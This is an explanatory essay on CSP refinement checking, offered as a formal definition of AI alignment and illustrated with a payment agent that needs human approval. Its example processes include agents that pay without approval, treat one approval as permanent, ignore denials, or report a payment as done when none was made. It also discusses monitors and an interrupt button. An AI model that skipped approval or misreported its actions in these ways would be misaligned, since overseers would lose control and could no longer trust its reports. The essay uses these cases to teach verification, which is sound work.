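# Refinement between specification and implementation as a definition of AI alignment

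## What does it mean for a system to refine a specification?

In computer science, refinement is a relation between two descriptions of a system's behaviour. The specification describes what the system is allowed to do, and the implementation describes what it can do. The implementation refines the specification when the specification permits everything the implementation can do. Programmers have used refinement since about 1970, mostly to build software in small steps and prove that each step broke nothing.

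AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and much of it now concerns agents. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act. It can read files, send mail or make payments by calling tools, which are other programs. A tool protocol is the set of rules for messages between an agent's software and its tools, such as which message must come first and what a reply looks like. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used example.

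An agent's tool calls are separate, visible actions, and people have rules about when it may make them. Systems like this, which keep exchanging messages with their surroundings, can be described mathematically in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a formal language that the British computer scientist Tony Hoare first published in 1978. In CSP, "the system does what the specification permits" has an exact meaning, which makes it a tempting definition of alignment.

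### Events, processes and two kinds of choice

*Communicating Sequential Processes* (CSP; Hoare, 1985) begins with a vending machine that has two kinds of event: *coin*, the insertion of a coin, and *choc*, the extraction of a chocolate. An event is atomic, so nothing can happen halfway through it, and an action that takes time needs one event for its start and another for its finish. The set of events used in a description is its alphabet, and choosing an alphabet means deliberately leaving things out. Hoare's description omits the machine's colour and weight, and has no event for refilling it. CSP also ignores who starts an event. The customer inserts the coin and the machine releases the chocolate, but CSP treats both as events in which the machine takes part.

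A process is a mathematical description of which events a system can perform and in what order. The smallest one is STOP, which performs nothing at all. Hoare reads it as a broken object, one that has the physical means to act and never does. Longer processes grow out of it by prefixing:

`coin → STOP`

"Accept a coin, then do nothing more." The arrow always has an event on its left and a process on its right. To describe a machine that keeps going, a process can mention its own name:

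`VM = coin → choc → VM`

A process can be defined by an equation that contains its own name, as in "accept a coin, give a chocolate, start again." At least one event has to come before the name on the right-hand side. The equation `X = X` doesn't define a particular process, because every process solves it.

CSP has two operators for choice, and a great deal depends on the difference between them. The first is external choice:

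`P □ Q`

The surroundings choose between P and Q, but only through the first event. *Concurrent and Real-time Systems* (Schneider, 2000), a textbook on CSP, gives the example of a bus station where two routes, the 37 and the 111, serve the same journey. The passenger chooses by boarding one of them. In a variant, the passenger cannot read the numbers, so boarding either bus is the same event, and the passenger finds out only afterwards whether the fare is 90 or 70.

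`P ⊓ Q`

In an internal choice, written P ⊓ Q, "the system behaves like P or like Q, and its surroundings have no influence on which." Schneider's example is Henry Ford, who offered his customers any colour so long as it was black. A customer who will accept a car of any colour must accept a black one, and a manufacturer who has promised only "some colour" may supply black every time. In a specification, ⊓ works like a contract clause in which the customer agrees in advance to let the builder choose. The builder can construct both P and Q and choose between them at each run by tossing a coin or according to the available resources, or can build only P.

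The remaining two operators put systems together and cover up their insides. Parallel composition is

`P ∥ Q`

When two processes P and Q run in parallel, an event in both their alphabets happens only if both take part. Schneider compares a shared event to a handshake and to a team of movers lifting a piano. The lift is one event however many people join in, and any one of them can prevent it by not being ready. Adding a component to a system can therefore restrict what the system does.

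`P \ C`

Hiding gives "P, with the events in C turned into internal steps that no observer sees." *CSP Refinement*, a page from the manual of the refinement-checking program FDR, gives an example. A sender takes in a message, passes it to a receiver over an internal channel, and waits for an acknowledgement before taking the next one. The receiver delivers the message and then acknowledges it. Hiding the internal channel and the acknowledgement leaves a plain alternation of message in and message out, exactly as if there were one component with room for one message. Schneider argues that hiding belongs in the description of a design and not in a specification, because internal events have no place in a specification.

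### A payment agent

With these pieces one can specify an agent that must obtain approval before it pays:

`SPEC = request → ask → (approve → ((pay → done → SPEC) ⊓ (failed → SPEC)) □ deny → stopped → SPEC)`

A user requests a payment, and the agent asks a person with the authority to approve it. If that person approves, the agent either pays and reports that it has done so, or reports that the payment failed. If the person denies the request, the agent reports that it has stopped. In every case, the process then returns to the start and waits for the next request. The alphabet has eight events: *request*, *ask*, *approve*, *deny*, *pay*, *done*, *failed* and *stopped*.

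The choice between *approve* and *deny* is external because the approver makes it, so the agent must be ready for either. If the formula used ⊓ there instead, an agent that could receive approvals but not denials would satisfy it, which would defeat the purpose of the approval step.

After an approval the choice is internal because tools can break. Suppose the specification allowed only `pay → done → SPEC` after *approve*, and the payment service went down. The agent would have a valid approval but no way to pay, and *pay* would be the only event allowed next. It could do nothing, which would look from outside just like Hoare's broken machine, or it could report *done* for a payment it never made. Reporting the problem honestly would violate the specification. With *failed* in the alphabet, the agent can report the problem truthfully and go on to the next request. Neither the user nor the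 approver controls whether the service is up, so ⊓ is the right operator. However, the formula doesn't restrict why a payment fails, so it also permits failures that aren't caused by a broken tool.

The event *pay* is also a simplification, since it represents a successful payment as a single step. SPEC cannot express the case where the call goes out but no confirmation arrives, and the money may or may not have moved. Following Hoare's rule for actions that take time, a finer specification would have one event for sending the payment and another for its completion, with other events permitted in between. That specification would be longer and harder to read, and the coarse version will do for most purposes below.

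### Why inclusion and not equality

Refinement is inclusion of behaviours:

`SPEC ⊑ IMPL  means  behaviours(IMPL) ⊆ behaviours(SPEC)`

SPEC ⊑ IMPL reads "IMPL refines SPEC". The notation often confuses readers at first because ⊑ and ⊆ seem to point in opposite directions. The specification is on the lower side of ⊑ even though it has more behaviours, because ⊑ ranks processes by how good they are from the customer's point of view. In Hoare's glossary, P ⊑ Q means that Q is as good as P or better, and more predictable processes are better in this sense.

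Take an agent whose payment tool never breaks:

`AGENT = request → ask → (approve → pay → done → AGENT □ deny → stopped → AGENT)`

Everything AGENT can do, SPEC permits, so AGENT refines SPEC. It never performs *failed*, and that is no fault. Now take an agent that skips the approval:

`HASTY = request → pay → done → HASTY`

HASTY can perform *request* and then *pay*. SPEC does not permit this sequence, so HASTY does not refine SPEC. The sequence is a counterexample, meaning a particular behaviour of the implementation that the specification rules out. *Refinement overview* (2016), which introduces how to write a refinement checker, explains that a failed check produces a counterexample of this kind.

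A specification in this style states what a system may do, and the system need not do everything it permits. For example, SPEC can report a failure and AGENT cannot. If conformity required exactly the behaviours of SPEC, AGENT would not conform because it is too reliable, and its builder would have to make it fail occasionally. Which omissions are acceptable depends on what one counts as a behaviour.

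Whether one part refines another depends on which properties are considered. *CSP Refinement* illustrates this with rivets. Replacing an aluminium rivet with a stronger iron one leaves a bridge at least as good as before, but it makes an aircraft worse because weight matters there. CSP offers three main views of a system, which consider, in turn, the sequences of events it can perform, the events it can refuse, and whether it can run internally forever. AGENT refines SPEC in all three.

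Brookes, Hoare and Roscoe's *A Theory of Communicating Sequential Processes* models a process as a set of possible behaviours, and the internal choice P ⊓ Q as the union of the sets for P and Q. Each set lies inside that union, so P and Q both refine P ⊓ Q. The case of Ford's black cars follows directly. The same model contains a process named CHAOS, which can do anything and can also refuse to do anything. Its set of behaviours contains every other, so every process refines it, and the value of a proof of refinement therefore depends on the specification.

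### From stepwise refinement to CSP

The idea is older than CSP and began with programs that take an input, compute and stop. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) asks how anyone could know that a machine meets its specification, using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testing can therefore reveal errors but never prove that there are none, and Dijkstra concluded that programmers have to structure programs so that the structure supports an argument for their correctness.

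Stepwise refinement was one answer. Back (1980), in *On the notion of correct refinement of programs*, credits the technique to Dijkstra and to the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, and illustrates it with a program that computes X to the power Y by simple arithmetic. The program uses three variables, which start at u = X, v = Y and z = 1, and it maintains the relation

`u^v · z = X^Y`

throughout. When v reaches 0, the relation reduces to z = X^Y, and z is the answer. The first version of the program has a loop with a single instruction in it: decrease v so that the relation still holds. No computer can execute that line. It is a small specification inside the program, and it leaves open how to do the decreasing. One way is to subtract 1 from v and multiply z by u. Another is to halve v and square u whenever v is even, and to subtract only when v is odd. For 2 to the power 10, the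 subtracting version goes round the loop ten times and the halving version five. Both are correct refinements of the same line.

Back had already written a doctoral thesis on the correctness of such steps at the University of Helsinki, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (1978). The 1980 paper gives a general definition: a program P′ refines a program P if P′ satisfies every specification that P satisfies. Back remarks that requiring the two to have identical input and output would be too restrictive in many cases. Two consequences of the definition carry over to CSP. Refinement is transitive, so a chain of small correct steps adds up to one large correct step. And if one treats specifications as abstract programs that need not run, then under mild conditions satisfying a specification is a special case of refining a program. CSP can therefore use one language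 for both the system and its desired properties, while most other formal methods, as *Refinement overview* notes, need separate languages.

Back treats a program as a function from a starting state to a final one. Brookes and colleagues explain that this is inadequate for programs that run in parallel, because one must also describe how a program continues to interact with its environment. Their 1984 paper supplied the mathematics for this, which Hoare's 1978 version of CSP had lacked, and Hoare's book followed in 1985.

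The payment agent is an example of what the older picture would miss. Suppose one agent obtains approval and then pays, while another pays and then obtains approval. Both produce the same final state, with the bill paid and an approval on file. They differ only in the order of events, which is what the rule is meant to control.

### The definition, and the two links inside it

Under this candidate definition, an AI system is aligned when it refines its specification, that is, when the specification permits everything the system can do. How much of alignment this captures is a separate question. The word "its" covers two different claims, and it helps to distinguish them early.

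The claim that a system refines its specification is mathematical. Given a process for each, refinement either holds or does not, and a proof or a counterexample can settle the question. Dijkstra (1988) wrote in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* that a program, by itself, "is no more than half a conjecture". The specification is the other half, and the programmer's job is to turn the complete conjecture into a theorem. For an AI agent, somebody also has to establish that the process in the theorem describes the actual agent. Hoare's vending machine cannot deliver a toy battleship because no such event is in its alphabet, but an agent with access to email can send an email even if the modeller left that event out.

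The other claim links the specification to what people want, and no calculation inside CSP can establish it. SPEC requires an approval before every payment but does not mention amounts. An agent that obtains approval for 50 euros to the landlord and then sends 5,000 euros to a stranger still performs *request*, *ask*, *approve*, *pay* and *done* in the right order, so SPEC allows it. To rule this out, the specification could use CSP events that carry data and require `approve.50.landlord` before `pay.50.landlord`. The agent could still have misled the approver about what the 50 euros were for.

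Programmers knew this difficulty long before AI agents existed. According to the blogger egdaylight, Dijkstra in later years called the step from an informal problem to a formal specification "the Pleasantness Problem" and took the step from specification to program more seriously. Those priorities are reasonable for someone building a multiplier, since hardly anyone disputes what multiplication is, but when an agent spends other people's money, much of the disagreement is likely to be about the specification.

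## What does trace refinement guarantee, and how is it checked?

The simplest of CSP's three views of a system keeps a record of visible events and nothing else. A trace is a finite sequence of events that a process can perform from its start, and traces(P) is the set of all the traces of P. Angle brackets mark a trace. Hoare's broken object STOP has only one, the empty sequence ⟨⟩. A machine that takes a coin and then breaks has two:

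`traces(coin → STOP) = {⟨⟩, ⟨coin⟩}`

Such a set is never empty, because it always contains ⟨⟩, the record of an observer who has seen nothing yet. It is also prefix-closed, meaning that if it contains a sequence, it contains every shorter sequence made by cutting off the end. For example, an observer who has recorded *request*, *ask*, *approve* must earlier have recorded just *request*, *ask*.

The traces of a large process follow from those of its parts. For a → P they are ⟨⟩ together with every sequence that consists of a and then a trace of P. Hiding deletes the hidden events from each trace. If an agent looks up the payee's account number before it asks for approval, and the modeller hides the lookup, the agent has the same traces as one that skips the lookup. For the two kinds of choice the rule is

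`traces(P □ Q) = traces(P ⊓ Q) = traces(P) ∪ traces(Q)`

A list of events doesn't show who chose between them, so external and internal choice look identical in this model. This is a serious limitation, as the silent agent at the end of this section will show, but the model is easy to work with and is enough to catch many problems.

Trace refinement is inclusion of these sets:

`SPEC ⊑T IMPL  means  traces(IMPL) ⊆ traces(SPEC)`

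HASTY, the agent that skips the approval, fails this test because it has the trace ⟨request, pay⟩, and SPEC's only trace of length two is ⟨request, ask⟩. An agent that paid first and asked for approval afterwards would fail at the same point. Its trace ⟨request, pay, ask, approve⟩ begins with ⟨request, pay⟩, and a prefix-closed set that contains the longer trace must also contain the shorter one.

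### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide requirements on a running system into safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never pays without approval. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. (This is Fred Schneider, not the author of the CSP textbook.) They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that halts repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if the set contains all of the program's executions, which is the same kind of inclusion as in refinement. Their two definitions, where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ, come to this:

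`safety:  for every σ outside P there is an i such that no β puts σᵢβ in P`

`liveness:  for every finite α there is a β that puts αβ in P`

An execution that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, an unapproved payment breaks a rule that requires prior approval, even if someone approves it later. A liveness property is one that no finite beginning of an execution can rule out. "Every request gets an answer" is a liveness property because, even after a user has waited a week, the answer may still come tomorrow, so an observer can never say that the agent has broken the rule.

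Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every execution except those that are in S but not in P. An execution is then in both S and L exactly when it is in P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. Every execution with that beginning would then be in S but not in P. Deleting these executions from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S. So any rule for the payment agent, however it is worded, splits into a part about what must never happen and a part about what must eventually happen.

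Trace refinement covers only the safety part because sets of traces are prefix-closed. A specification that permits ⟨request, ask, approve, pay, done⟩ must also permit ⟨request⟩. An agent that accepts a request and then does nothing has only the traces ⟨⟩ and ⟨request⟩, both of which the specification permits. No set of finite traces can require the remaining events to happen. *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking* (Laveaux, Groote and Willemse, 2019) describes trace refinement as preserving only safety properties. If the specification rules out a bad sequence of events, so does every process that refines it.

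Trace refinement guarantees safety only to the extent that visible events can reveal a violation. Laveaux and colleagues give deadlock as an example of what it fails to exclude, although Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties. Both are right, because Alpern and Schneider's executions consist of states, so a stuck state appears in the record, whereas a CSP trace consists only of events. A process that is stuck after *request* leaves the same trace as one that is about to continue.

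That still covers many of the rules people have for agents, such as no payment before approval, no deletion before a backup, and no email to anyone outside the company. Any violation of these rules happens at a specific event, which a monitor can block at run time.

### Searching pairs of states

SPEC starts again after every payment, so it has infinitely many traces, and no program can compare two infinite sets one member at a time. But SPEC only ever passes through a handful of states, and a refinement checker such as FDR searches those instead. It turns each process into a labelled transition system, which is a graph with a node for every state and an arrow for every step. An arrow carries the name of an event or, for an internal step, the Greek letter τ. SPEC has eight states:

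```
0 —request→ 1        1 —ask→ 2
2 —approve→ 3        2 —deny→ 7
3 —τ→ 4              3 —τ→ 5
4 —pay→ 6            6 —done→ 0
5 —failed→ 0         7 —stopped→ 0
```

The two internal steps out of state 3 are the internal choice between paying and reporting a failure.

A checker can walk through the two graphs together and test at each step whether SPEC can do whatever the agent does, but *CSP Refinement* warns that this can raise false alarms. State 3 is an example. After *approve*, SPEC may have moved to state 4, where paying is allowed, or to state 5, where *failed* is the only event. If the checker compared a paying agent only with state 5, it would wrongly report a violation.

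The checker avoids this by first putting the specification into a normal form, using what automata theorists call the subset construction. Each node of the new graph is a set of states, namely all the states that SPEC could be in after a given trace. The first node contains the initial state and whatever internal steps can reach from it. For each event, the checker then collects every state that SPEC can get to by that event, allowing for internal steps before and after, and makes that set the next node. For SPEC the result is:

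| Node | States of SPEC | Permitted events and where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| N0 | 0 | *request* to N1 |
| N1 | 1 | *ask* to N2 |
| N2 | 2 | *approve* to N3, *deny* to N5 |
| N3 | 3, 4, 5 | *pay* to N4, *failed* to N0 |
| N4 | 6 | *done* to N0 |
| N5 | 7 | *stopped* to N0 |

The internal steps are gone, and each trace now leads to exactly one node. Any event missing from a row leads to the empty set, ∅, meaning no state of SPEC is compatible with the events so far.

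The search runs over pairs of a node from this table and a state of the agent, starting with N0 and the agent's initial state. An internal step by the agent updates only the state, while a visible event updates both the node and the state. If the node ever becomes ∅, the search stops and reports the events that led there. If the search runs out of new pairs without reaching ∅, refinement holds.

Laveaux and colleagues prove that this method is correct, meaning that a pair containing ∅ is reachable exactly when the implementation has a trace that the specification lacks. The key step is showing that a trace leads to ∅ in the normal form exactly when it is not a trace of the specification.

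The search on HASTY starts with N0 and HASTY's initial state. HASTY performs *request*, which N0 permits, and the node becomes N1. HASTY's only event is now *pay*, but N1 permits only *ask*, so the node becomes ∅ and the checker reports the trace ⟨request, pay⟩.

A less obvious fault needs a longer search. Suppose an agent asks for approval the first time and then treats one approval as permission for good, much like an "always allow" button:

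`LAX = request → ask → (approve → pay → done → FREE □ deny → stopped → LAX)`

`FREE = request → pay → done → FREE`

The first round contains no violation. LAX passes through N0, N1 and N2, then through N3 and N4 if the approver agrees or N5 if not. A denial leads back to the initial pair, which the search has already seen and can drop. After *done* the node is again N0, but the agent is now in the initial state of FREE, so the pair is new and the search continues from it. *Request* leads to N1, where FREE can perform *pay* but the specification does not allow it. After going through eight pairs, the search finds the counterexample ⟨request, ask, approve, pay, done, request, pay⟩. A tester who tried only one payment, or any number of denials, would have missed this violation.

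No shorter counterexample exists, because of the order in which FDR searches. Gibson-Robinson, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *FDR3* that their version searches breadth-first. It visits every pair one step from the start, then every pair two steps away, and so on, so the first violation it finds is also one of the shortest. People have to read these counterexamples to work out what went wrong, and shorter ones are easier to follow.

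For AGENT, the well-behaved agent whose tool never breaks, the search visits six pairs before finding nothing new. Checking those six pairs is enough to verify infinitely many traces, including ones with a million payments in a row. Because the search covers every pair of states that the agent and the specification can reach together, it can show the absence of errors, which Dijkstra pointed out that testing can never do.

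### What the search costs

Deciding trace inclusion between finite-state processes is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time on some inputs. Laveaux and colleagues credit the hardness result to *CCS expressions, finite state processes, and three problems of equivalence* (1990). That paper also shows that deciding a stricter relation, strong observational equivalence, takes only polynomial time. This relation compares processes state by state, which takes less computation than comparing the sequences they can produce.

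The trouble comes from the subset construction. A specification with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, and the normal form may need a large share of them. Suppose a rule permits an *audit* event only if the twentieth event back was a payment. A process with 21 states can express this rule by nondeterministically choosing a payment and then counting the next 19 events. The normal form is deterministic, so it must record which of the last 20 events were payments, and that takes 2²⁰ nodes, a little over a million. If the rule looked back 40 events, the normal form would need about a trillion.

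People seldom write specifications like that. *CSP Refinement* reports that normalisation makes the specification smaller in most real examples, often dramatically so. Normalising SPEC reduces its eight states to six nodes. The checker normalises only the specification, and the implementation can be arbitrarily large and unpredictable. The number of pairs is at most the number of implementation states times the number of nodes, so checking an agent with a billion states against SPEC gives at most six billion pairs.

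Implementations do get that large, since the states of parallel components multiply. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combinations. Gibson-Robinson and colleagues ran FDR3 on a server with 16 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. Their largest search covered 19.8 billion states in a little over seven hours and needed about 300 GB of storage, much of it on disk. Three other tools could not complete that search, though they were up to three times faster on problems that fitted into memory. The University of Oxford describes a version of FDR3's successor, FDR4, that spreads the work over a cluster of computers.

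The search can also be reduced by using antichains, collections of sets none of which contains another, as Laveaux and colleagues do. Suppose the search has already dealt with some state of the implementation paired with the set {4}, and later meets the same state paired with {3, 4, 5}. The larger set permits everything the smaller one does, so the second pair can't lead to a violation unless the first one did, and the search can skip it. An earlier team had published algorithms of this kind with proofs of correctness. Laveaux and colleagues found that the team's trace algorithm was sound, but that two of the theorems, about checks that go beyond traces, were false. A verdict of "refines" therefore depends on the checker being right, whereas anyone can check a counterexample by replaying it by hand.

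All of this assumes a finite number of states. The previous section suggested events that carry data, such as `pay.50.landlord`, and amounts of money have no natural upper limit. When variables range over an infinite domain, trace inclusion is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every case. *Abstraction Refinement and Antichains for Trace Inclusion of Infinite State Systems* (Iosif, Rogalewicz and Vojnar, 2014) gives a procedure that is correct whenever it stops but may run forever. With a tool like FDR, the usual solution is to restrict the model to a few amounts and payees. Somebody then has to argue that any fault that occurs with real amounts would also appear in the restricted model. That argument is probably easy if the agent merely copies the amount from the approval to the payment, but it may not be if the agent adds up invoices and compares the total with a limit.

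### The attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol

The best-known success of trace refinement is the discovery of an attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol, a security protocol of three short messages. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) describes how the FDR refinement checker found the attack. The protocol had gone unbroken for 17 years, and someone had published a proof that it was correct.

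Its purpose is to let two parties on a network, A and B, make sure of each other's identity. Each has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Each also makes up a nonce, a random number for use in a single run of the protocol. Leaving out the steps in which the parties fetch each other's keys, it goes like this:

1. A sends B its own name and a nonce Na, encrypted for B.
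2. B sends back Na together with a new nonce Nb, encrypted for A.
3. A returns Nb, encrypted for B.

Only B could have read the first message, so when Na comes back, A concludes that it is talking to B. B likewise concludes that it is talking to A when Nb comes back, because only A could have read the second message.

Lowe wrote A and B as CSP processes and put them in parallel with a third process, the intruder. The intruder can overhear and intercept any message, decrypt those meant for itself, replay those it cannot read, and make up new ones from the nonces it has learned. It is also an ordinary user of the network, so A may quite innocently start a conversation with it. The specification for B's side of the bargain was tiny. With the event names shortened, it reads:

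`AUTH = A_starts_with_B → B_accepts_A → AUTH`

All other events may happen at any time. B may accept a session with A only if A has started one with B, which is the same kind of rule as "pay only after approval".

FDR confirmed the corresponding rule for A, which never accepted a session with B unless B had taken part. For B's rule, it returned a counterexample with eight events before the forbidden one. A starts a session with the intruder and sends it Na. The intruder decrypts this message, encrypts it again for B, and passes itself off as A. B replies with Na and Nb, encrypted for A. The intruder can't read the reply but forwards it to A, and it looks like the answer A expects from the intruder. A decrypts it and sends Nb back, encrypted for the intruder, who now has the number that was supposed to prove A's identity to B. B then accepts a session with A, although A has never tried to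 talk to B.

The attack exploits the way two runs of the protocol can interleave. It doesn't break any encryption, and both A and B follow their instructions exactly. This kind of flaw is hard for a person to see, but an exhaustive search finds it routinely. Lowe fixed the protocol by adding B's name to the second message. When the intruder forwards that message, A finds B's name where it expects the intruder's and stops.

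FDR found no attack on the repaired version, but it searched only a system with one A, one B and a single nonce for each. Lowe extended the result to systems of any size by proving by hand that an attack on any of them would imply an attack on this small one. The attack on the original protocol begins with A starting a session with the intruder, so FDR could not have found it if Lowe had modelled the intruder as an outsider with whom A would never start a session.

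### The agent that does nothing

Since ⟨⟩ is in every set of traces, and it is the only trace of STOP,

`SPEC ⊑T STOP`

holds for every specification whatsoever. An agent that never reacts to anything will never pay without approval, and it will never break any other rule that one can write as a set of traces. Repeating the check or enlarging the search makes no difference, because there is no fault of the permitted kind to find.

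An agent can also pass the trace check even if it stops partway through a task. Laveaux and colleagues give the example of a cash machine whose specification lets a customer ask for 20 and receive either one 20 note or two 10s, after which the machine is ready for the next request. An implementation that gives the first customer a 20 note and then freezes permanently passes the check. A payment agent that obtained approval, sent the money and then stopped without reporting *done* would also pass, even though the user would not know whether to try again.

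Chalmers and Pedersen (2025), in *A Fair Kernel-Lock-Free Claim/Release Protocol for Shared Object Access*, give an example of the same weakness. A process that can keep repeating an event, but may also stop by its own internal choice, trace-refines a process that repeats the event and never stops. They were using FDR to verify a lock, a mechanism that lets programs take turns with a shared resource. A lock that lets no program in would be safe but useless, so they relied on the failures model, which records what a process can refuse as well as what it has done.

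The approval step suffers too. Here is an agent that can receive a yes but not a no:

`DEAF = request → ask → approve → pay → done → DEAF`

SPEC offers the approver an external choice between *approve* and *deny* to exclude agents like DEAF. But traces do not distinguish external from internal choice, and every trace of DEAF is a trace of SPEC. DEAF still never pays without approval, but an approver who wants to refuse has no way to tell it so, and it waits indefinitely for an approval.

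## How do failures expose deadlock and refusal to act?

DEAF passes the trace check although it is never ready for a denial. CSP's failures model also covers what a process can refuse, so a specification can require an agent to act as well as forbid it to misbehave.

### Refusals and stable failures

A state is stable if the process has no internal step left to take from it. A stable state refuses a set of events X if none of the events in X is possible there. Schneider describes a refusal as the outcome of an experiment in which an observer offers the process every event in X, waits as long as necessary, and sees nothing happen. A stable failure is a pair

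`(s, X)`

where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the process can refuse after s. The word "failure" is misleading, since nothing need have gone wrong. A vending machine that holds back its chocolate until someone pays has the failure (⟨⟩, {choc}), and its owner would complain if it didn't.

Only stable states count, because an offer made in an unstable state can vanish. Suppose an agent shows a cancel button while it prepares a payment and removes the button when the preparation is complete:

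`(cancel → STOP □ ready → pay → STOP) \ {ready}`

Hiding turns *ready* into an internal step. A quick user can cancel before that step, so ⟨cancel⟩ is a trace. But the agent may take the hidden step first and reach a stable state where *pay* is the only possible event. This makes (⟨⟩, {cancel}) a failure, which means the user can't count on being able to cancel.

Failures also separate the two kinds of choice, which traces confuse. Take the processes

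`P = a → STOP □ b → STOP`

`Q = a → STOP ⊓ b → STOP`

Both have the traces ⟨⟩, ⟨a⟩ and ⟨b⟩. In P the surroundings choose, so P starts in a stable state that offers both events and can refuse neither. Q first takes an internal step, after which it offers only *a* or only *b*. Before any visible event, their refusals within the alphabet {a, b} are:

```
P:  ∅
Q:  ∅, {a}, {b}
```

Q can't refuse {a, b}, because one of the two events is possible whichever way its internal choice goes. Someone who wants to be sure of a response from Q must therefore offer both. For any processes P and Q, P ⊓ Q has all the failures of P and all those of Q. The failures of P □ Q are the same except on the empty trace, where P □ Q can refuse a set only if both P and Q can refuse it.

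Failures refinement is inclusion again, now for two sets:

`SPEC ⊑F IMPL  means  traces(IMPL) ⊆ traces(SPEC)  and  failures(IMPL) ⊆ failures(SPEC)`

The condition on traces is still needed because a process that never settles into a stable state has no failures to compare. In the example, P refines Q, but Q does not refine P. If *a* and *b* are *approve* and *deny*, a builder may replace an agent that picks one of the two answers by itself with an agent that accepts either, but not vice versa.

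### The payment specification with refusals

We only need to label each node in the previous section's normal form of SPEC with what SPEC cannot refuse there. We exclude state 3 because it is unstable.

| Node | Stable states of SPEC | What SPEC cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|
| N0 | 0 | *request* |
| N1 | 1 | *ask* |
| N2 | 2 | *approve*, and also *deny* |
| N3 | 4, 5 | *pay* and *failed* together, though it may refuse either one |
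| N4 | 6 | *done* |
| N5 | 7 | *stopped* |

STOP, which passes every trace check, fails here at once. It can refuse any set of events from the beginning, so it has the failure

`(⟨⟩, {request})`

SPEC always accepts a request in its initial state, so an agent that refuses one there fails the check. DEAF accepts the request and asks for approval but then refuses a denial, so it fails with (⟨request, ask⟩, {deny}). The agent that pays and then freezes without telling the user fails with (⟨request, ask, approve, pay⟩, {done}). AGENT still passes, because although it refuses *failed* after an approval, N3 allows this as long as *pay* remains possible.

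The search over pairs of states works as before, with an extra test whenever the implementation is in a stable state. *CSP Refinement* points out that the checker needs to test only the largest set that the state refuses, because a process that can refuse a set can also refuse any subset of it. According to Cocotec's *Refinement Checking*, a page of the FDR4 manual, a counterexample in this model is a trace after which the implementation either performs an event that the specification rules out or refuses a set of events that the specification cannot refuse.

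The guarantee is conditional because, as Schneider remarks, a process can never ensure by itself that an event happens; its environment may not take part. SPEC requires the agent to be ready for *deny*, but the approver still has to send it. This form of CSP also doesn't model time, so an agent that replies after a week of computing doesn't count as refusing. A user who has waited ten minutes can't distinguish that agent from one that will never reply. The checker can tell them apart because it works on the graph of states and checks whether any transition leads out of a state.

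Conditions on refusals can also describe a stop button. CSP has an interrupt operator, △, and the process

`AGENT △ (halt → SKIP)`

behaves like AGENT until *halt* occurs, which may be at any point, and then ends. SKIP is the process that only terminates. It signals this with a special event, ✓, so that a process that has finished its work doesn't look like a broken one. Schneider derives a general rule for this construction: whatever the interrupted process does, the combination cannot refuse the interrupting event until that event occurs or the process terminates. AGENT never terminates by itself, so *halt* stays available in every stable state. The engineer still has to build the agent so that the formula describes it, for instance by placing the button in the surrounding software, out of the language model's reach.

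### Deadlock

A process deadlocks when it reaches a stable state in which it refuses its entire alphabet. If Σ stands for the alphabet, P can deadlock after the trace s exactly when

`(s, Σ) ∈ failures(P)`

*CSP Refinement* gives a specification for the absence of deadlock:

`DF = ⊓ a ∈ Σ . a → DF`

DF repeatedly picks an event from the alphabet by internal choice. It can refuse any set of events except the whole alphabet, and a process is free of deadlock when it refines DF. SPEC is free of deadlock because every row of the table contains an event that SPEC can't refuse, and every process that refines SPEC is therefore free of deadlock too. But a process can be free of deadlock without refining SPEC. HASTY pays without asking, yet it refines DF because it always has a next event ready.

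Two processes that are each free of deadlock can deadlock when they run together. A shared event needs both of them, so either one can block it. If P refuses X, Q refuses Y, and they share all their events, then P ∥ Q refuses X ∪ Y. In Schneider's example, two movers, Pete and Dave, each repeatedly decide by internal choice whether to lift a piano or a table. Either man alone may refuse the piano or the table but not both. If Pete chooses the piano and Dave chooses the table, the pair refuses both and deadlocks.

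The same thing can happen when a monitor supervises an agent. Suppose HASTY runs in parallel with a monitor that permits exactly what SPEC permits. After *request*, HASTY can perform only *pay*, but the monitor permits only *ask*. The monitor prevents the unapproved payment, but the system deadlocks with the user's request still open. A practical monitor would return an error message, but that helps only if the agent can react to it.

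### A tool that asks a question back

Tool protocols are a natural setting for this kind of deadlock. In MCP, the server provides the tools, and the agent's software is the client. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server request more information during a tool call. AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway* lists user confirmation and authentication among the things a tool may need before it can proceed. A payment tool might well need both. Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) describes how the server sends its request to the agent, the agent shows it to the user, and the user fills in a form, opens a link, declines or cancels.

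Now take a client whose programmer thought of a tool call as a question with one answer, and a server that asks back:

`CLIENT = call → result → CLIENT`

`SERVER = call → elicit → answer → result → SERVER`

They synchronise on all four events. Both are ready for *call*, so it happens. Afterwards their refusals are:

```
CLIENT offers result, refuses {call, elicit, answer}
SERVER offers elicit, refuses {call, answer, result}
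```

The two refusal sets together cover the whole alphabet, so CLIENT ∥ SERVER has the failure (⟨call⟩, {call, elicit, answer, result}) and deadlocks after call. Its only traces are ⟨⟩ and ⟨call⟩. Each program runs as written, and checking the traces of either program, or of the two in parallel, finds no forbidden event.

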